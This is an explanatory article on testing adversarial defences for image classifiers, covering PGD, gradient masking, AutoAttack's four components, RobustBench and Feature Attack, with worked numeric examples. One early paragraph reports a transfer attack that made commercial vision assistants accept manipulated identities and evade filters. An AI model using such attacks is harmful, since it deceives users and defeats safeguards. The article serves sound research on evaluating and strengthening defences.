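# Adaptive attacks, Feature Attack and AutoAttack as tests of adversarial defences

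## What an attack can and cannot show about a defence

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. To a person, it normally looks the same as the original. Researchers described the effect in the early 2010s and have since proposed many defences. They test a defence by attacking it, which means searching for adversarial examples and counting how often the search succeeds. A low count can mean either that the defence is strong or that the search was poor, and researchers cannot tell which from the count alone.

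The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed small image changes on publicly available vision models and then gave the altered images to commercial assistants that answer questions about pictures. This is called a transfer attack because the attacker computes the change on one model and tries it on another. The researchers needed no new attack algorithm to achieve success rates from 22% to 100% across six models in tests of identity manipulation and filter evasion.

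### The threat model

Whether a defence works depends on what the attacker may do, which a threat model states in advance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The goal may be any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

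The capability is usually a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. Under a budget of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower every colour value by up to 8. This budget limits the ℓ∞ norm of the change. The other common choice, the ℓ2 norm, measures the overall length of the change, so a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger images of ImageNet. These limits come from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same.

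According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), attacks at 8/255 alter the test images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, which would make the budget unrealistically generous to the attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that budgets of this type match real threats poorly. They still defend using them, arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though success under the budget does not guarantee success under those conditions.

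Researchers usually assume the attacker has white-box access, which means knowing the network's architecture, its weights and how the defence works. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular draw. This assumption comes from cryptography, where, under Kerckhoffs' principle, designers treat the method as public and keep only a replaceable key secret. A black-box attacker can at most send images to the network and see its outputs.

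An attacker must also keep to the threat model. If a defence's designers claim robustness to perturbations of up to 8/255, an adversarial example at 16/255 may be interesting, but it does not refute their claim.

### The attack as a search

Attacks need a measure of how badly the classifier is doing on an image, and they borrow it from training. The loss is a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The most common version, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. For an image x with correct label y and a network f, the attacker's problem is then

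maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ in which no colour value differs from x by more than ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this problem inside a second one. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, while the defender looks for network weights that keep even this worst loss low. Neither problem has a practical exact solution for large networks, so attackers search step by step. Their standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs.) One step is

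new x′ = Project( x′ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x′) ).

The gradient records, for each colour value, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. The sign keeps only the direction, α is the step size, and the projection moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. Take three colour values from an image partway through an attack with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2:

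| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 250 |
| Before the step | 126 | 57 | 255 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.30 | −0.02 | +0.70 |
| After moving by 2 | 128 | 55 | 257 |
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 56 to 72 | 242 to 255 |
| After projection | 128 | 56 | 255 |

Value 1 moves by a full step and lands exactly on its limit. Value 2 also moves by a full step, although its gradient is tiny, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. That would put it 9 away from the original, so the projection returns it to 56. Value 3 still has budget left, but it stops at 255, the maximum colour value.

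The gradient describes only the area close to the current image, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and cruder attack, takes a single step of the full size ε.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting the two side by side as standard practice. Robust accuracy is always specific to a particular attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against several attacks at a budget of 8. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps, because each attack was better than the last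 at finding altered images that the network mislabelled.

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this for a network of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Each adversarial example that an attack finds is proof of a failure, since anyone can check that the image lies within the budget and that the network mislabels it. If the attack finds nothing, the image may be safe, or the search may have missed an adversarial version. The measured robust accuracy counts both kinds of image as robust, so it may be higher than the true value but never lower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate one way past a defence, while a defender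 has to show that no way exists.

Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no permitted change can alter the label. Occasionally this bound is close to the upper bound from attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained with provable guarantees in mind. The certificate showed that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, and the attacks showed that it was at most 93.96%. For most networks, the available certificates give bounds far below those from attacks, and readers get only the upper bound.

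When two attacks run on the same model with the same images and budget, the one that leaves the lower robust accuracy gives the more accurate estimate, because both figures lie at or above the true value. This holds however much computation each attack uses, however clever its design, and whether or not it was built for the defence being tested. The images and budget must match because a figure from a few hundred images can differ by chance from the figure for the whole test set, and a figure at a larger budget measures a different quantity.

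Combining attacks image by image is better still, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose a network labels ten clean images correctly, one attack breaks images 1 to 4, and another breaks images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they break six images, so the best available upper bound on robust accuracy is 40%.

Comparing two defences is less reliable than comparing two attacks. If the best attacks so far leave defence A with 50% robust accuracy and defence B with 45%, the true values could still be 10% for A and 44% for B. Ranking defences by these upper bounds makes sense only to the extent that the attacks came about equally close to the true value for each defence.

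### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient to find inputs with a higher loss. Some defences make the gradient unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for techniques that produce a model without useful gradients.

Suppose an attacker may raise one colour value by up to 8. The loss is 0.1 for an increase of 0 to 2, 0.4 for 3 to 5, and 2.6 from 6 upwards, where the label is also wrong. An increase of 6 therefore produces an adversarial example within the budget. But the loss is flat around the starting point, so the gradient and its sign are zero there, and PGD does not move however many steps it takes. The tester records that the input survived the attack. Trying all nine settings would reveal the adversarial example in this case, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072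 colour values, which is too many to try every combination.

A flat loss is only one form of the problem. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also lists gradients that point the wrong way or are too noisy to follow. Defenders can produce any of these by accident.

One defence was deliberately designed so that slight changes to an image make the network's predictions jump. It replaces a standard component of the network with one that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, and a slight change to the image alters which outputs are largest. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network built this way, with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, at a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). One gradient-based attack left accuracy at 79.28%, so it succeeded on no image. Two others lowered accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%. A fourth attack,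 which tries random changes instead of using gradients, lowered it to 20.44%. Counting every image on which any of the four attacks succeeded brought accuracy down to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% that the defence's designers had reported.

An attacker who can use gradients has strictly more information than one who cannot, so when a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list further warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or robust accuracy stops falling as the budget grows. The last is easy to check, because with a budget of half the colour range an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can do better than guessing at that budget, so an attack that leaves accuracy above chance is faulty. They also examined nine defences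 from a leading 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

### The kinds of defence and the kinds of attack

Some defences are more prone to this problem than others. Adversarial training, the approach of Mądry and colleagues, computes adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Detection adds a component that rejects suspicious images but also rejects some harmless ones. Purification tries to restore the clean image and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Other defences also act at test time, for example by transforming the image at random or running a small optimisation before answering.

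An adversarially trained network is still an ordinary function with ordinary gradients, so standard attacks tend to work on it as intended. They often do not work as intended on defences that act at test time, so Croce and colleagues exclude three groups from their ranking: classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each image. They say they would include these groups if someone found a reliable standard test for them.

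Any of three kinds of attack can give the lowest upper bound. AutoAttack runs four preset attacks in the same way on every model. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of the RobustBench ranking, but Croce and Hein, who built it, proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and expressly not as the ultimate attack. Feature Attack is also a fixed recipe, but it optimises the network's internal features, the numbers its inner layers compute, instead of its output scores. Someone designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks to get past thirteen published defences, even though the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests of their own.

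## How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack is a program that takes a classifier, a set of labelled images and a perturbation budget, runs four attacks with preset parameters, and returns a robust accuracy. The user chooses only the threat model. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many published defences had passed only weak tests. Most designers had tested with PGD, which requires the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A poor choice weakens the attack and makes the defence look better.

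Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. They also objected that most papers relied on PGD or a weaker related attack, so a single weakness could make a whole evaluation unreliable. They therefore combined four attacks that tend to fail on different networks. In the table, a query means running one image through the network and reading the scores.

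| Component | What it searches for | Preset budget | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within the budget | 1 run of 100 steps | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Nine particular wrong labels, one at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps | Cross-entropy gradients that shrink to zero |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that gives each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps | Sensitivity to step size and to the scale of the scores |
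| Square Attack | Any wrong label, by random changes | 5,000 queries | Gradients that mislead |

An image that survives all four has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 random changes.

### APGD and its step size

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, makes the same basic move as PGD but sets the step size itself. One step has two parts:

z = Project( xₖ + η · sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = Project( xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

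The first line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The second line moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of the previous movement. This momentum term keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are still large.

The step size starts at twice the budget. With a budget of 8, that is 16, enough to carry a colour value from one end of its permitted range to the other. APGD then reviews its progress at preset checkpoints, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

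- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first checkpoint comes after 22 steps, and at least 17 of them must raise the loss to avoid the first condition. If only 12 do, APGD cuts the step size from 16 to 8 and continues from the image with the highest loss so far. APGD therefore searches across the whole permitted range early in a run, then refines the best image it has found.

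Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. The comparison was demanding because the best version of PGD varied by network, so a tester would have had to run all six to find it. Most of the networks where APGD did worse had masked gradients. On these, PGD did best with a step of twice the budget, at which it behaves more like random search than gradient ascent.

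### Cross-entropy and the DLR loss

A better step size does not help if the gradient is zero, and cross-entropy can produce a zero gradient even on a network that is easy to fool. The cause is the scale of the logits, the raw scores that a classifier's last layer computes for each class. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. To compute cross-entropy, the program first turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

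Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. The network still gives every image the same label, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. The probabilities, however, change a great deal. Suppose the logits for a picture of a cat are 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for deer and −1 for truck:

| Logits multiplied by | Logits | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | DLR loss |
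|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 0.865 | 0.145 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 50, 30, 10, −10 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 500, 300, 100, −100 | 1 minus about 10⁻⁸⁷ | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −0.5 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The weight on the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is that class's probability, and the weight on each wrong class is its own probability, so all the weights shrink towards zero as p approaches 1. At the original scale, the weight on cat is 0.135. At a hundred times the scale, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for single precision, the number format in which networks usually run, so the computer stores it as zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but a zero gradient stops the attack from moving.

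Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD barely lowered the accuracy until they divided the logits by a constant. APGD with cross-entropy did no better, leaving accuracy at 79.67%. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16% without any rescaling.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". For an image whose correct class is y, the loss is

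DLR = − (logit of y − largest logit of a wrong class) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the cat, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is also −0.5 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect, since the formula uses only differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and rises above 0 once a wrong class has the largest logit.

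The denominator includes the third-largest logit because dividing by the gap between the two largest would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, and the attack could not increase it. With the third-largest logit included, the loss rises as the second-largest logit moves closer to the correct class's logit and further from the third-largest. The label changes when the runner-up's logit overtakes the correct class's.

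AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss, in which the attacker aims at one particular wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = − (logit of y − logit of t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

For the cat, the denominator is 5 − (1 − 1)/2 = 5. The loss is −0.4 if the target is dog and −0.8 if it is deer. The averaging matters for deer because, with the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 as long as deer remained the third-ranked class.

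The nine targets are the wrong classes with the largest logits on the clean image. They include every wrong class for CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version after testing both versions on 36 networks for colour photographs. The targeted version left a lower robust accuracy on 35 of them, even when the untargeted version had five random restarts. On one network, accuracy was 48.41% after the untargeted attack and 35.93% after the targeted one.

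### FAB

APGD looks for a high loss inside a fixed budget. FAB, or Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that gives the image a wrong label, and AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the change fits the budget. (Despite its name, FAB is a fixed attack. The "adaptive" describes how it sets its own steps.)

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the decision boundary, the set of images on which the correct class and a wrong class have equal logits. The true boundary is curved. FAB treats it as flat near the current image, which makes its distance easy to estimate. For an ℓ∞ budget, the estimate is

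distance ≈ |difference between the two logits| / (sum of the absolute values in that difference's gradient).

Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 2, and changing every colour value by one unit in the most damaging direction would reduce the lead by 0.5. The boundary is then about 4 units away. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would make the lead 200 and the reduction per unit 50, so the estimate would still be 4. FAB therefore avoids the scaling problem of cross-entropy, and it has no step size to set badly.

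Each round works as follows:

1. FAB finds the point on the estimated boundary closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image.
2. It moves to a weighted average of the two, with a small overshoot to get across the real boundary. The pull towards the original keeps the change small.
3. If the new image has a wrong label, FAB records it and moves 10% of the way back towards the original.
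4. It estimates the boundary again from the new position.

After the last round, a short search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original reduces the change a little more.

Because FAB looks for the smallest change, a single run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at only one budget, but it includes FAB because FAB succeeds on some images where APGD fails. The preset version of FAB is targeted to save computation, because an untargeted version needs a separate gradient for every class at each step, which is a thousand gradients on ImageNet.

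### Square Attack

APGD and FAB both use gradients, so a defence that masks gradients can make both fail. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues described an attack that needs only the network's scores. It makes random changes to the input and keeps only those that shrink the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

Successful ℓ∞ attacks usually push nearly every colour value to the edge of its permitted range, so Square Attack tries almost only random changes that do this. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by the full budget. Then, at each step, it picks a square at a random position and shifts each of the three colours up or down by twice the budget across the whole square.

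If a colour value is 120 and the budget is 8, the stripes change it to either 112 or 128. Adding 16 then gives 128 in both cases, because the projection brings 144 back down to 128. Each step thus sets a whole patch to either the top or the bottom of its allowed range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose square patches because most image networks analyse small square areas of an image and react strongly to changes of this shape.

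The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the first square is 29 pixels wide. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, and the squares are 4 pixels wide by the end of AutoAttack's 5,000 queries.

Square Attack starts at the edge of the budget, so it can work even where the loss is flat, as it was when PGD failed in the earlier example. It is the weakest of the four components on ordinary adversarially trained networks for colour photographs, because making random changes is slower than following good gradients. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was usually the strongest.

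### The per-image worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly and all four components fail to change the label. According to Croce and colleagues, the program runs the components in sequence, giving each one only the images whose labels the earlier components failed to change.

Suppose that, of the ten images from the previous section, APGD with cross-entropy can break images 1 to 4 and targeted APGD with DLR can break images 3 to 6. AutoAttack runs the cross-entropy version on all ten and sets images 1 to 4 aside. It then runs the DLR version on images 5 to 10 and breaks 5 and 6. FAB and Square Attack run on images 7 to 10. If both fail on all four, the robust accuracy is 40%, compared with 60% for either version of APGD alone. Skipping images that are already broken saves computing time without affecting which images count as broken.

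The average for the two versions of APGD is 60%, but that figure would be misleading here because an attacker who can run both will use whichever works on each image.

Croce and Hein's results for four published networks show how much the components differ. The figures are percentages. The last network classifies MNIST digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
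|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Controlling level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Controlling level sets, digits | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 |

For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient-based components give nearly the same robust accuracy, and combining all four lowers it by only 0.24 points compared with the best of them. For the network with bilateral adversarial training, the combined attack lowers robust accuracy by 1.84 points compared with FAB, the best single component, so on nearly 2% of test images FAB fails but another component succeeds. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack on either level-set network would have concluded that it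 barely worked.

Across all the networks that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best component, whereas each of the other components was more than 58 points behind on at least one network.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on defences from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences in the preceding two years. They used the designers' own networks when available and otherwise retrained them from the published code. The main part of the study covered 49 networks without random components.

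For 48 of the 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the one network where AutoAttack's figure was not lower, the designers had reported 52.81% after running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack gave 52.84% with much less computation.

The largest drop in robust accuracy was on a network for handwritten digits, from a reported 64.25% to zero. One CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%, and another from a reported 31.4% to zero. Most adversarially trained networks lost only a few points, and these small differences are somewhat uncertain because some designers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set.

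The re-evaluation also changed the ranking of the defences. One network trained with bilateral adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, about 20 points above the reported figure for the network of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93%, about 17 points below the Mądry network's accuracy under the same attack.

Used alone, targeted APGD with DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. Many of the original evaluations had therefore failed because of a poor loss or step size, and could be corrected without an attack designed for the particular defence.

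### RobustBench

RobustBench, the public ranking of defended classifiers, has used AutoAttack as its standard test since it launched in 2020. Its maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures, and they require a public paper and access to the network's weights. By 2021, the ranking for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 listed 63 networks.

The maintainers of RobustBench restrict the kinds of classifier they accept and test every entry with AutoAttack. They explain on the home page that they don't require adaptive attacks because these take a great deal of time and cannot be standardised. They also accept results from outside attacks, and each entry shows both the AutoAttack figure and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest from any evaluation. On the project page, they write that they care about the best known figure and regard AutoAttack and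 adaptive attacks as complementary.

For most entries the two figures are almost identical. In late 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 65.88% under AutoAttack and 65.87% in its designers' own evaluation, which combined AutoAttack with another targeted attack. In April 2026, the leader on RobustBench had 73.71% for both figures and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The top robust accuracy rose by about 8 points in more than five years, and the leader still fails on more than a quarter of the test images at this budget. A network trained without any defence, which RobustBench included for comparison, had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

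The second-place network shows why the extra column matters. Its designers took the leading network and added an operation called MeanSparse, which simplifies the numbers passed between layers. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy seemed to rise from 73.71% to 75.28%. A later test used APGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces an operation that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. That test lowered the robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%.

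The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes. RobustBench lists a network with 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding MeanSparse appeared to raise this to 44.78%, but APGD with BPDA lowered it to 42.25%. In both cases AutoAttack's estimate was only about two points too high, but that error accounted for the whole apparent improvement.

### What AutoAttack assumes

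The standard version of AutoAttack receives a function that takes an image and returns logits. It works as intended if that function has a few properties.

The function should be deterministic, meaning the same image always gives the same logits. APGD measures its progress by comparing the loss before and after each step, and Square Attack keeps or discards a change after a single comparison. If the logits vary at random, some of these comparisons are wrong. FAB has an additional problem because it stops just past the decision boundary, where a slight variation in the logits can restore the correct label.

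The defence should also be differentiable, with gradients that point towards a higher loss. Some defences round colour values to a few fixed levels, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so Square Attack is the only component that still works. Defences that run an optimisation on each image before making a prediction may have gradients in principle, but computing them can take an enormous amount of computation.

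Finally, AutoAttack assumes that the defence only has to label images correctly. If the defence also has a detector that rejects suspicious images, AutoAttack ignores it and tries only to change the label, so it may produce images that the classifier mislabels but the detector rejects. A different search might find images that get past both, and the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't measure how easy that search would be.

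The published *AutoAttack* code (Croce and Hein, 2020) includes a version called "rand" for defences with random components. It uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which means that at each step the attack computes the gradient 20 times, each with a new random draw, and follows the average. It runs only the two forms of APGD, with cross-entropy and with the untargeted DLR loss, and leaves out FAB and Square Attack.

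Cross-entropy, often the poorer loss on deterministic networks, does slightly better on networks with random components. An adversarial example that barely changes the label on one random draw may fail on the next. Cross-entropy keeps pushing down the probability of the correct class, so the wrong label is more likely to hold from draw to draw. In their 2020 study, Croce and Hein ran nine tests on six networks with random components. In three tests, they averaged gradients over 20 draws. The other six tests involved three related networks on which randomness had little influence, so they attacked one without averaging and reused the images on the other two. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

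In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic warnings to AutoAttack. Some appear when a classifier seems to be random, has zero gradients or runs an optimisation loop. Another appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based components have run. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that means more than 20 images. Such a result is one of the signs of gradient masking described earlier.

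The threshold came from one case, the defence with jumping predictions described earlier, on which Square Attack improved on the gradient-based components by more than 10 points. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. In 2021, it was the only network in the ranking with this warning.

The warning can appear only if Square Attack succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, so a defence may avoid triggering it by defeating both. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that mask their gradients and shows that choosing among several of them at random also defeats Square Attack. The paper estimates that the robust accuracy of these combinations is close to the best published under AutoAttack but almost zero under adaptive attacks.

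## How Feature Attack works

A feature attack alters an image to change the activations in a hidden layer, and relies on the later layers to turn that change into a wrong label. AutoAttack's four components instead all evaluate an altered image using the logits from the network's last layer. When the gradients of the output loss are misleading, gradients from a hidden layer may still lead to adversarial examples.

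The output of a hidden layer is a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Early layers respond to simple textures and deeper layers to more complex objects. In Wide ResNet-28-10, a network common in CIFAR-10 research, the last stack has 640 maps of 8 by 8 positions, or 40,960 numbers. Global average pooling then replaces each map with its average, and a final layer computes the ten logits from the 640 averages.

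### Matching and displacement

Write g(x) for the features of image x at a chosen layer, and D for a distance between two sets of features. Feature matching pulls the features towards those of a target image t from another class:

minimise D( g(x′), g(t) ) over all images x′ within the perturbation budget.

Feature displacement needs no target. It pushes the features away from those of the clean image:

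maximise D( g(x′), g(x) ) over all images x′ within the perturbation budget.

Euclidean distance and cosine distance are both common. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance. Cosine distance is 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|), where a and b are the two feature vectors. It ignores the vectors' lengths and is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

Matching is the older idea. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the "feature adversaries" of Sabour and colleagues, which minimise the Euclidean distance to another image's features while limiting the change to each colour value. *FDA* (2019), short for Feature Disruptive Attack, uses displacement. In its tests on one large network, the attack produced a much higher cosine distance between clean and attacked features than other attacks did.

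A displacement attack cannot start from the clean image. The distance there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient gives no direction to move in. Adding a small random change to the image first solves this.

In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) object that comparing feature maps position by position forces patterns to appear in the same places, although moving an object within an image doesn't change its class. For example, a map with four positions might have the values 4, 0, 0, 0 for the attacked image and 0, 0, 0, 4 for the target. The cosine distance is 1, so the attack appears to have made no progress. But both maps average 1, so after global average pooling the final layer receives the same number from each. Gao and colleagues therefore match statistics of the maps that do not depend on position.

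### The attack published as Feature Attack

The attack that goes by this name in tests of defences began as code. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, credit it to a repository called FeatureAttack by Daquan Lin, whose GitHub account is Line290. They abbreviate it to FeaAttack and describe it in an appendix. It is a matching attack that uses cosine distance on the features just before global average pooling. For each test image, it works as follows:

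1. Pick 200 target images at random from other classes.
2. For the first target, start from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the features of the altered image and of the target, and the gradient of the distance between them with respect to the colour values.
4. Move every colour value by one eighth of the budget in the direction that shrinks the distance, then project back into the budget.
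5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 50 moves are complete, and check the label.
6. Do the same for the other targets. The image counts as broken if any of the 200 results has a wrong label.

As a formula, one move is

new x′ = Project( x′ − (ε/8) · sign(gradient of D(g(x′), g(t)) at x′) ).

Feature Attack uses PGD with a different loss, and it subtracts each gradient step instead of adding it because it is reducing a distance. With a budget of 8, each step changes a colour value by 1, so 50 steps are more than enough to cross the permitted range of 16. The full attack takes 10,000 gradient steps per image, over five times as many as AutoAttack's 1,900, although AutoAttack also makes 5,000 random changes.

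Dong and colleagues write that the attack minimises the cosine similarity between the altered image and the target. Because similarity is high when features agree, minimising it would push the image away from the target, and there would be little reason to choose a target from another class. Their loss is more plausibly a distance, such as one minus the similarity, and the steps above assume this.

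Similar names refer to different procedures. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), a "feature attack" is a way of visualising what a network has learned. It takes one feature in the layer before the logits and changes the image over 500 steps to make that feature's value as large as possible. The purpose is to show a person what the feature responds to, not to make the network mislabel the image.

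*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) presents a "feature space attack" that also tries to make a model predict wrong labels, but it changes pixels far more than PGD does. PGD adversarial training gave no protection against it, although the altered images lie outside a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### When moving the features changes the label

A feature attack optimises a distance, while a tester counts wrong labels. The two can come apart. Consider a network with only three features after pooling, where the cat logit is the first feature plus the third and the dog logit is the second plus the third. The clean image is a cat:

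| | Features | Euclidean distance from clean | Cosine distance from clean | Cat logit | Dog logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Cat |
| Change A | 9, 3, 0 | 6.32 | 0 | 9 | 3 | Cat |
| Change B | 3, 1, 6 | 6.00 | 0.53 | 9 | 7 | Cat |
| Change C | 1.9, 2.1, 0 | 1.56 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 2.1 | Dog |

Change A triples every feature, which keeps the logits in the same order. Change B raises a feature that adds equally to both logits. Only change C changes the label, because it moves the features across the decision boundary, even though it is by far the smallest in Euclidean distance and its cosine distance is only a quarter of B's. A displacement attack would select A or B, depending on its distance measure.

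Matching gives the attack a specific goal. If the altered image had the same features as a picture of a dog, the remaining layers would compute the same logits and the network would give both images the same label. The budget usually stops the attack well before that point. Suppose the original image's features are 3, 1, 0 and the target's are 1, 3, 0. Moving 40% of the way gives 2.2, 1.8, 0, which the network still labels a cat, while moving 60% of the way gives 1.8, 2.2, 0, which it labels a dog. The attack therefore depends on finding a target whose class the image can reach within the budget, which is why trying 200 targets helps.

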